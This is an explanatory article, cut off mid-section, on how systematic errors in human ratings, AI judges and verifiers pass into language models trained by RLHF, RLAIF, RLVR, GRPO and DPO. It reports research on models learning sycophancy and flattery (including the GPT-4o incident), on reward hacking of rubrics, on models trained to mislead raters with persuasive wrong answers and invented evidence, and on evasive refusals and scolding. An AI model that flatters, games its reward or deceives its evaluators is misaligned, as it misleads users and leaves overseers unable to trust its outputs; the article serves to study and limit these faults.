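# How Bias in Human and AI Feedback Passes into Trained Models, and How to Limit It

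## How feedback trains a language model

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Suppose the raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. A model trained on those ratings tends to agree with mistaken users more often than it did before.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it through two stages. First, a learned reward picks up the raters' preference, and then an optimiser trains the model to score highly on that reward. This can happen even if nobody wants a flattering model. Other consistent errors can enter the model in the same way, such as a judge's preference for long answers or a marking script that rejects "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2".

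### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Its first and longest stage of training, on web text, teaches it to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it on example questions with good answers, so that it replies. Feedback training usually starts from this fine-tuned model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the earlier fine-tuning gives the model particular text to imitate, token by token, whereas feedback marks whole responses as better or worse.

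The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. The model is the *policy*, written π(y|x): the probability of response y given prompt x. The *base policy* is the model as it stood when the feedback training began. One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a collection.
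2. The policy generates one or more responses. Sampling involves chance, so responses to the same prompt differ.
3. An evaluator judges them. It may be a person, another model or a program.
4. The judgment becomes a number, the reward, either directly (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) or through a separate model that predicts what the evaluator would prefer.
5. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, so that high-reward responses become more probable and low-reward ones less.

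Then the loop starts again with other prompts and a slightly different policy.

Training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces in step 2. The reward is usually a single number for the whole response, which may be hundreds of tokens long. If an answer scores well, training therefore reinforces its correct facts, its polite opening and its agreement with the user, regardless of which of them raised the score.

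### Four kinds of feedback

A user might ask, "You can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, can't you?" Response A is "yes" with some history added, and Response B is "no" with an explanation of why not.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person reads two responses and picks the better one. The choice doesn't record how much better it was, or why. Each choice is also expensive. Lambert puts the price at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars.

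*Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) replaces the human rater with a language model, the *judge*, which costs less than a cent per verdict. Anthropic introduced the term with its Constitutional AI method, in which the judge picks whichever of two responses better fits a written principle. The verdict has the same form as a human one, so the rest of the training process can stay the same. A judge can also mark a response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that particular prompt, so that the policy gets partial credit instead of only a win or loss. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. The sycophancy case suggests that the bias in human data is little only by comparison.

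A *critique* carries more information than a single preference. In one, a reviewer might explain that response A repeats a myth, and that the Wall is far too narrow to make out at that distance. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods by how much of this wording they keep. At one end, the model trains on the critique itself together with a revised answer. Further along, verbal judgments are used only to decide which outputs stay in the training set, or are reduced to a score for each step of the reasoning. At the far end, only a single preference remains. Developers can also use a critique without turning it into a score. They run one model twice over the same response, once with a hint from the critique in its input and once without, and train the version without the hint to match the token probabilities of the version with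 it. One risk of such rich feedback is that a model may learn to follow critiques whether or not they are right.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) bases the reward on an automatic check instead of an opinion. *Tulu 3* (2024), the training recipe that introduced the term, keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. If the task is to add the primes below 20, a short script extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with 77 and returns 1 or 0. The *verifier* can also be a set of tests for a program or a proof checker for a formal proof. Unlike a comparison, it scores each response separately, so every response to a prompt can pass, or none. But the result is typically a single bit, and it reflects only what the verifier checks. A response that reaches 77 through two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as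 one that adds correctly.

### From comparisons to a reward

Comparisons cover only the responses that somebody compared, while the training loop needs a score for each new response that the policy generates. The usual remedy is a *reward model*: a language model with an added output layer that gives one number for a prompt and response. The standard link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

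P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(x, A) is the reward of response A to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it. To fit the model, the developers choose the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

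The formula can also be used to calculate rewards from choices. Suppose two answers are otherwise equally good, and raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55% of the time. The reward gap that reproduces this rate is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The raters' slight preference for agreement has become extra reward that the policy can get on every prompt where the same preference holds.

The score used in training is therefore a *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is how well the response meets the designer's intention, and no part of the training loop has direct access to it. This applies to verifiers too. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish the reward the designer intends from the one the verifier gives, and they point out that the intended reward is itself a choice. The lucky 77 is a verifier error if the designer wants valid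 reasoning, but not if the designer wants only right answers.

### From a reward to a new policy

Pure reward-seeking would drive the policy towards whatever scores highest, however strange. The standard objective therefore has a brake:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy matches the base policy and grows as the policy shifts probability to responses that the base policy rarely gave. The weight β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. (Some papers, including that of Shapira and colleagues, use β for the inverse quantity, so a larger β means stronger optimisation.) The exact solution multiplies the base probability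 of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty, which leaves them relying heavily on the verifier that supplies the reward. Lambert notes that they do so because their training runs are long and they regard verifier rewards as less prone to over-optimisation.

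To raise the probability of good responses, an algorithm needs a standard for "good". *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes that standard from the policy's own attempts at the same prompt. It samples a group of responses, 64 per question in that work, and scores each one. From each score it subtracts the group's average, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly the update raises or lowers the response's probability, and it applies equally to every token. If two responses out of eight pass a check, for example, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt gives the policy no reward signal. Subtracting the average also removes any error that raises every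 score in the group by the same amount, but not an error that favours some responses over others.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective and solve it for the reward. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the optimal policy and under the base policy. When they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, the constant cancels because the formula uses only differences in reward, which leaves a loss that depends on the policy alone. Training raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, with larger steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL penalty remains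 implicit in the comparison with the base policy. In a sense, the policy also acts as its own reward model. Basic DPO works from a fixed set of comparisons and needs no fresh responses during training. It offers no protection against bad comparisons, so if the raters favoured agreement, the loss rewards agreement directly.

### Random and systematic errors

A pass-or-fail reward can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* rewards a bad response, and a *false negative* withholds reward from a good one. The false positive rate is the share of bad responses that pass, and the false negative rate is the share of good responses that fail. When feedback compares two responses, a wrong verdict has both effects, because the worse response gets the reward that the better one should have received.

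These rates don't show whether a marker's errors are random or systematic. Suppose two markers each grade 1,000 wrong answers and pass 50 of them, a false positive rate of 5%. The first marker is tired and makes *random* errors, meaning that, given that an answer is wrong, no other property of it changes its chance of passing. The second passes exactly the 50 wrong answers that open by endorsing the user's own guess. These errors are *systematic*, which is what "bias" means here. They depend on a property of the prompt or the response, so they recur whenever the property does, and the policy may learn from them during training. The policy can get more wrong answers past the second marker by endorsing more guesses, but nothing it writes will get more past the first.

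A policy can exploit only some systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi reserve the word *exploitable* for a systematic false positive whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The script that rejects "0.5" for "1/2" makes systematic false negatives, which lower the policy's reward and may push it towards one notation. A wrong entry in an answer key affects a single question, and the policy can't control how often it gets that question.

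### Where an error can enter

The evaluator is the most obvious source of bias. Human raters have personal tastes and limited time, and judge models have their own tendencies. For verifiers, Gupta and Joshi list four ways bias can enter: wrong or incomplete reference answers, the software that extracts and normalises the final answer, the checker or test suite itself, and any access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings.

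A reward model can introduce errors even when the comparisons it learns from are flawless. It generalises from a finite sample, and it may give higher scores to a feature that the better answers happened to share but that didn't make them better. Bradley–Terry also assumes that one score per response can explain all the choices, which fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy changes and produces responses unlike those in the comparisons. For this reason, *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's recent output. RLVR usually has no reward model and DPO has no separate one, so neither is open to these errors in quite the same way.

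Shapira and colleagues treat the optimiser as something that can amplify a bias in the reward but not create one. That holds for the idealised objective, but real algorithms introduce distortions of their own. For example, a run that cuts off overlong responses and scores them as failures penalises some that were heading towards a right answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses receive the same reward. If a checker wrongly passes one of sixteen bad answers, that answer gets an advantage of about 3.9, whereas a correct answer in a group that is half right gets an advantage of 1. The algorithm cannot distinguish the wrongly passed answer from a correct one. *DeepSeekMath* notes that current methods rely fully on the reward signal, even though nobody can guarantee that it is reliable.

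Finally, a model's outputs can be reused as training data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model by running reinforcement learning, sampling responses from the result, fine-tuning on those that passed a filter, and then running reinforcement learning again. Lambert gives the size of that fine-tuning set as about 800,000 samples. If a bad response that earned a reward also passes the filter, it becomes an example to imitate, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. Iterative GRPO has a related weakness, because at each round it resets the reference point of the KL penalty to the current policy. The penalty then measures distance from a model that may already have the error, so it discourages a return to the original behaviour as much as a move further away.

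## Systematic errors in human ratings

A rater comparing two chatbot answers can judge tone and clarity quickly, but checking the facts takes time and sometimes expertise. Raters therefore rely on clues, such as whether an answer fits what the user already believes, how thorough it looks and how confident it sounds. These clues often correlate with quality, but a model trained on their ratings can learn to produce them without making its answers better.

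### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a taste for agreement in hh-rlhf, a public dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two responses. For 15,000 such pairs, the researchers had GPT-4 mark how the responses differed on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and fit with the user's beliefs. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from the marks:

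P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward difference. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

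Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response was chosen. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and in some variants of the analysis an authoritative tone had a larger effect than agreement with the user. No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24.

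Users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them, so the regression doesn't show that the raters were wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and then score how far each response agreed with it. They applied this to hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users who compare two models' answers, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table gives the chance that the preferred response agreed more with the user's claim than the other response did, minus the chance that it agreed less, in percentage points.

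| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is a preference for agreeing with valid claims. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured validation most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that called for correction. Even a preference for agreeing with valid claims may cause harm, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can teach a model that agreement itself earns reward, and the model may then agree with invalid claims too.

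To test whether a reward model would score truth above agreement, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and prepared three replies to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The endorsements were strong because a reward model had selected each from 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

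Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of replies, one endorsing a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so flattery can't explain their mistakes, and they apparently couldn't tell which reply was right.

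Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, with N up to 32. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. By Shapira and colleagues' theorem, the direction of the effect depends on whether agreeing responses earn more reward on average than the policy's other responses, which in turn depends on the policy and the prompts as well as the raters.

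The 2023 work relied on third parties' ratings, while newer experiments ask the people having the conversation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. The experiments had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from a dislike of being criticised.

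In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system. When asked which they would continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

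Making a model more agreeable doesn't always raise its ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different standing instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with it. The versions told to be agreeable got no higher satisfaction ratings than the version with no special instructions, which already sided with users 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. The version told to put accuracy first was rated 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the uninstructed one. On a separate test of factual questions with repeated pushback, 82% of the accuracy-first version's final answers were correct, compared with 60% for the uninstructed version and 9% for the most agreeable one. The experiment didn't separate agreement from tone, so people may have been less satisfied with the accuracy-first version because of how it disagreed.

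In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated neutral or mildly affirming replies as higher in quality than critical or sycophantic ones. They seem to mark down both bluntness and open flattery. If so, a model trained on their ratings should drift towards tactful agreement, which is harder to notice than flattery.

### Length and polish

The evidence on length is thinner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier findings. Kabir and colleagues found that people approve verbose but flawed answers. Singhal and colleagues trained a model to maximize a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

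It's hard to say how much of this is the raters' fault. Longer answers often contain more, so a rater may be right to prefer them, and a reward model can turn a mild preference for length into a stronger one. The misconceptions experiment has the same difficulty. The reward model nearly always ranked a true correction without an explanation below a polished falsehood, but usually ranked a true correction with an explanation above it. The explanation made the correction more informative as well as more impressive, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of polish. It does suggest that a correct answer with no visible support is at a serious disadvantage.

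### Persuasive wrong answers

A policy trained on such ratings may get better at producing answers that raters wrongly accept. Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned a bonus for correct judgments.

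The researchers trained the reading model against two different reward models. One was trained on judgments of arguments by evaluators who had no time limit, the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters. These were students who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This rule correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one student's verdicts did with another's (0.63). Whether a program was actually correct correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49.

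RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their answers more often:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed evaluators | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

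After the model was trained with the untimed evaluators' reward, raters did worse on the reading questions than chance, which would give a 50% error rate. They put in no less effort than before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves. Faulty programs then passed all three to five of a student's tests, although the model had never seen them.

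When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong. The optimisation was otherwise the same, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. The models were small by today's standards, at seven billion parameters each. The raters gave only right-or-wrong verdicts under a time limit, so the percentages may not carry over to raters with better tools, but a policy can learn to exploit raters' shortcuts regardless of these details.

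### Ratings before the consequences

A rating given at the end of a conversation can't reflect what happens afterwards. In Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment, the chatbot that endorsed its users received higher ratings, but those users were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. Across all three experiments, participants who received endorsing responses were also more convinced that they had been right. If that conviction later ends a friendship, the rating will already be in the training data. Developers can collect feedback later, but they have to plan for the delay.

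OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update that it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two public accounts, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

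The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more of the mechanism. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company calls this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes one change at a time. The thumbs signal is therefore a likely contributor, but it has not been shown to be the only cause.

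OpenAI's standard tests mostly had good results, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people appeared to like the new version. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Because the model had been trained to earn thumbs-ups, a trial that partly counted them was unlikely to reveal an error in those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded positively.

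By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user metrics look good, and to give long-term satisfaction far more weight when using feedback.

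### Tired and distressed raters

The same person may rate differently at the end of a shift than at the start. A tired rater might check fewer facts and judge a reply more by its length or how confident it sounds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what such changes would do to the training data. Their main example is distress. People who spend their days reading disturbing material may come to prefer replies that offer immediate, unconditional comfort.

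Suppose raters in their normal state prefer response A with probability p₀. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in an altered state, which changes that probability by δ, the dataset as a whole shows a preference of

p = p₀ + f·δ

If the altered state affects 20% of the labels and raises the chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points in each, an even choice becomes a 53% preference for A. The corresponding reward gap is about 0.12.

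That result follows from algebra with illustrative inputs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk infer that the problem is plausible from content moderation and safety labelling, where other researchers and journalists have documented heavy workloads, repeated exposure to violent material and little support. They did not measure the state of any preference rater, and it is still an open question whether the people who rank chatbot answers work under similar strain and whether it changes their choices. Under their framework, the hypothesis gains support if preferences drift within a session or with recent exposure to distressing prompts, even after allowing for topic, model version and changes in the instructions, and loses it if preferences stay stable. Only companies that keep histories for individual raters can run the most direct test.

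### What more raters can fix

A rating can be split into the response's true quality, an error that raters share, and an error specific to each rater. If the individual errors are independent and centred on zero, averaging the ratings of 100 people cuts the typical size of this error to a tenth but leaves the shared error unchanged. In the example above, hiring more people would not reduce the three-point shift towards A if the same fraction of labels still came from the altered state.

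Raters who work for the same vendor on the same schedule may also make correlated errors, which make the average less certain but don't change the size of the three-point shift. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters are in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Their average is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters.

Majority voting can make a shared error worse. In the Chatbot Arena row of Wen and colleagues' table, a single rater approved 47% of wrong answers before RLHF and 70% after. If we assume for simplicity that every wrong answer had the same chance of approval and that raters judged independently, a majority of five would have approved 44% before RLHF and 84% after. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences as one way to improve a reward model, which works on questions that the typical rater gets right.

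### Disagreement that is not error

A rater who approves a faulty program would normally withdraw the verdict after seeing the program crash. But when one rater finds a blunt reply rude and another finds it refreshing, neither has made a mistake to correct. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research on such differences. Sap and colleagues found that raters' identities and beliefs affect what they label as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models match the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people better than those of others.

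A single reward can misrepresent this kind of disagreement even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer the blunt reply. If the groups supply equal numbers of ratings, the average is 50% and the reward gap is zero, the same as if every rater were indifferent. If the first group supplies 70% of the ratings, the average is 62%, and the blunt reply gets a reward advantage of about 0.5 for every user, including those who dislike it. Adding raters from the same pool would make that figure more precise, but it would take a different mix of raters to change it.

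The three datasets also differ in their instructions and prompts. The hh-rlhf crowdworkers chose as if they had written the request themselves, Chatbot Arena voters judged answers to their own questions, and Community Alignment set out to record diverse values. The datasets' different scores for agreement therefore don't show that one population is more gullible than another.

When annotators have legitimate disagreements, developers can keep them in the data. Gordon and colleagues proposed "jury learning", which retains dissenting views instead of reducing them to one majority label. Davani and colleagues found that models trained to preserve individual annotators' perspectives can outperform models trained on the majority vote on subjective tasks.

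## Systematic errors in AI judges

A developer who changes the instructions for human raters has to pay for new ratings, but if a language model does the rating, the developer can edit the prompt and run it again. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave this as one reason for replacing human labels of harmfulness with a model's. They also expected that people would eventually be unable to check everything models do, and they wanted to state the goals of training in a short list that anyone could read. Their last reason was that their own crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, and the model trained on those choices often refused to discuss controversial questions.

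### How a model produces labels

Bai and colleagues had their assistant write two responses to each of many prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A second model received the conversation, the two responses as options A and B, and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asked which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The label was the probabilities that the second model gave to the letters A and B, rescaled to sum to 1. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

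Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.7 for A corresponds to a target reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, while a label of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of 4.6. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it usually settled on one response, and its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps the target gap below about 0.41.

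Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison slightly favours the AI labels, because the testers had instructions to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the workers who provided the human labels had simply picked the less harmful response. After too much training, the AI-trained policy scolded users or added stock reassurance that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", even in response to a question about white supremacy.

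Many newer systems score one response at a time against a rubric. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and 2 for asking about medication. A response that advises emergency care and asks about medication but doesn't list warning signs gets 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7.

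### The order of the responses

A judge that compares two responses should pick the same one whichever comes first. If swapping them changes its choice, *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls that a *position flip*. Flips are common. On 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts 25% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges comparing responses that contained advertisements averaged 31%.

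A flip rate doesn't show which position a judge favours, if any, because a judge that chose at random would flip half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) presents every pair in both orders and measures how far one position's share of wins departs from 50%. Among 21 judges, the departure ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. The judges in *BayesJudge* (2026) mostly favoured the second position. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the second response both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one.

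These measurements of judges probably overstate the danger to a trained policy, which can't choose the position of its own response. Suppose a judge would normally pick the better response 90% of the time, but on a quarter of pairs it picks the second response regardless of quality. If the training program randomises the order, the better response wins 80% of the time, and the reward gap falls from 2.2 to 1.4. That weakens the signal without favouring any particular trait. It would be worse if the program always put the newer model's response second, for example, because the judge would then reward whatever distinguishes that model's writing. Developers can detect the problem by judging each pair in both orders, or avoid it by scoring responses one at a time.

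### Length

*Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length. This correlation is easy to compute, but a preference for longer answers isn't always an error in either AI judges or human raters.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested for length bias while keeping correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. An unbiased scorer should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with and without the padding. All five reward models they tested failed. An older one favoured padding, while several newer ones penalised it, sometimes enough to rank a wrong answer above the padded correct one. The newer models' developers had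 curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers, and they seem to have overcorrected. The study tested reward models, so the size of these biases may differ in prompted judges.

A policy can also learn to write long responses because of what the judge is told to check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, using rubric scores from a fairly accurate judge as the reward. In a sample of these rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. The policy's responses grew much longer and contained more false claims.

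Three frontier models then compared the trained policy with the original. They preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9. A more accurate judge would not have prevented these declines, since the rubric hardly penalised length or error. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with reweighted rubrics, so they haven't shown that the rubric's imbalance caused them.

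### A judge's preference for its own style

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or a related model's, more than the quality justifies. It is hard to measure because, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out, a strong model that picks its own answer may be picking the better one. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) avoided this problem by using tasks where a program can check each criterion and looking only at criteria that the response had failed. Some judges were over 50% more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the response was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics need more judgment, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

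One explanation, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) takes from Wataoka and colleagues, is that judges favour familiar text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability, whoever wrote it. If so, a model that has learned to write like the judge should benefit too.

Developers often fine-tune a small "student" model on text from a stronger one, then have a strong model grade the student. Preference leakage is the inflation in the student's grade when the judge is related to the model that wrote the training text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three relations. The judge and the model that wrote the text may be the same model, one may inherit from the other (by further training or by learning from its outputs), or they may belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

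In the main experiment GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a student on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other on two benchmarks. For a pair of students, the leakage score is the average of

(W_own − W_mean) / W_mean

where W_own is a student's win rate according to its own teacher, and W_mean is the average of its win rates according to both teachers. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%. The table gives scores for students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT and Gemini models as judges.

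| Relation between judge and author of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect varied with the pair of judges. The same-model score was 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, but about zero with GPT-4o and Llama. Because the score compares two judges with each other, GPT-4o and Llama could still share a bias that it can't detect.

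The judges identified their own students' answers no better than chance. Style seems to matter more than recognition. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits but keep the content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

The students in these experiments imitated a teacher's text. Li and colleagues also trained students with DPO on a judge's verdicts, having GPT-4o and Gemini each choose between pairs of existing responses. The leakage score was 5.2%, so training on the verdicts passed on some of the judge's preferences, but far less than training on its text did.

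A judge's verdicts can also pass on traits that have little to do with style. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a biased judge passed behavioural traits to a neutral student through one-bit labels. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can be passed on through a judge's scores too. A developer who reads the labelled responses may therefore not see what the student will learn from them.

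### Lenience

A lenient judge passes bad work more often than it fails good work. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this leniency by comparing several judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on rubric criteria for 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The figures are percentages of all criteria judged.

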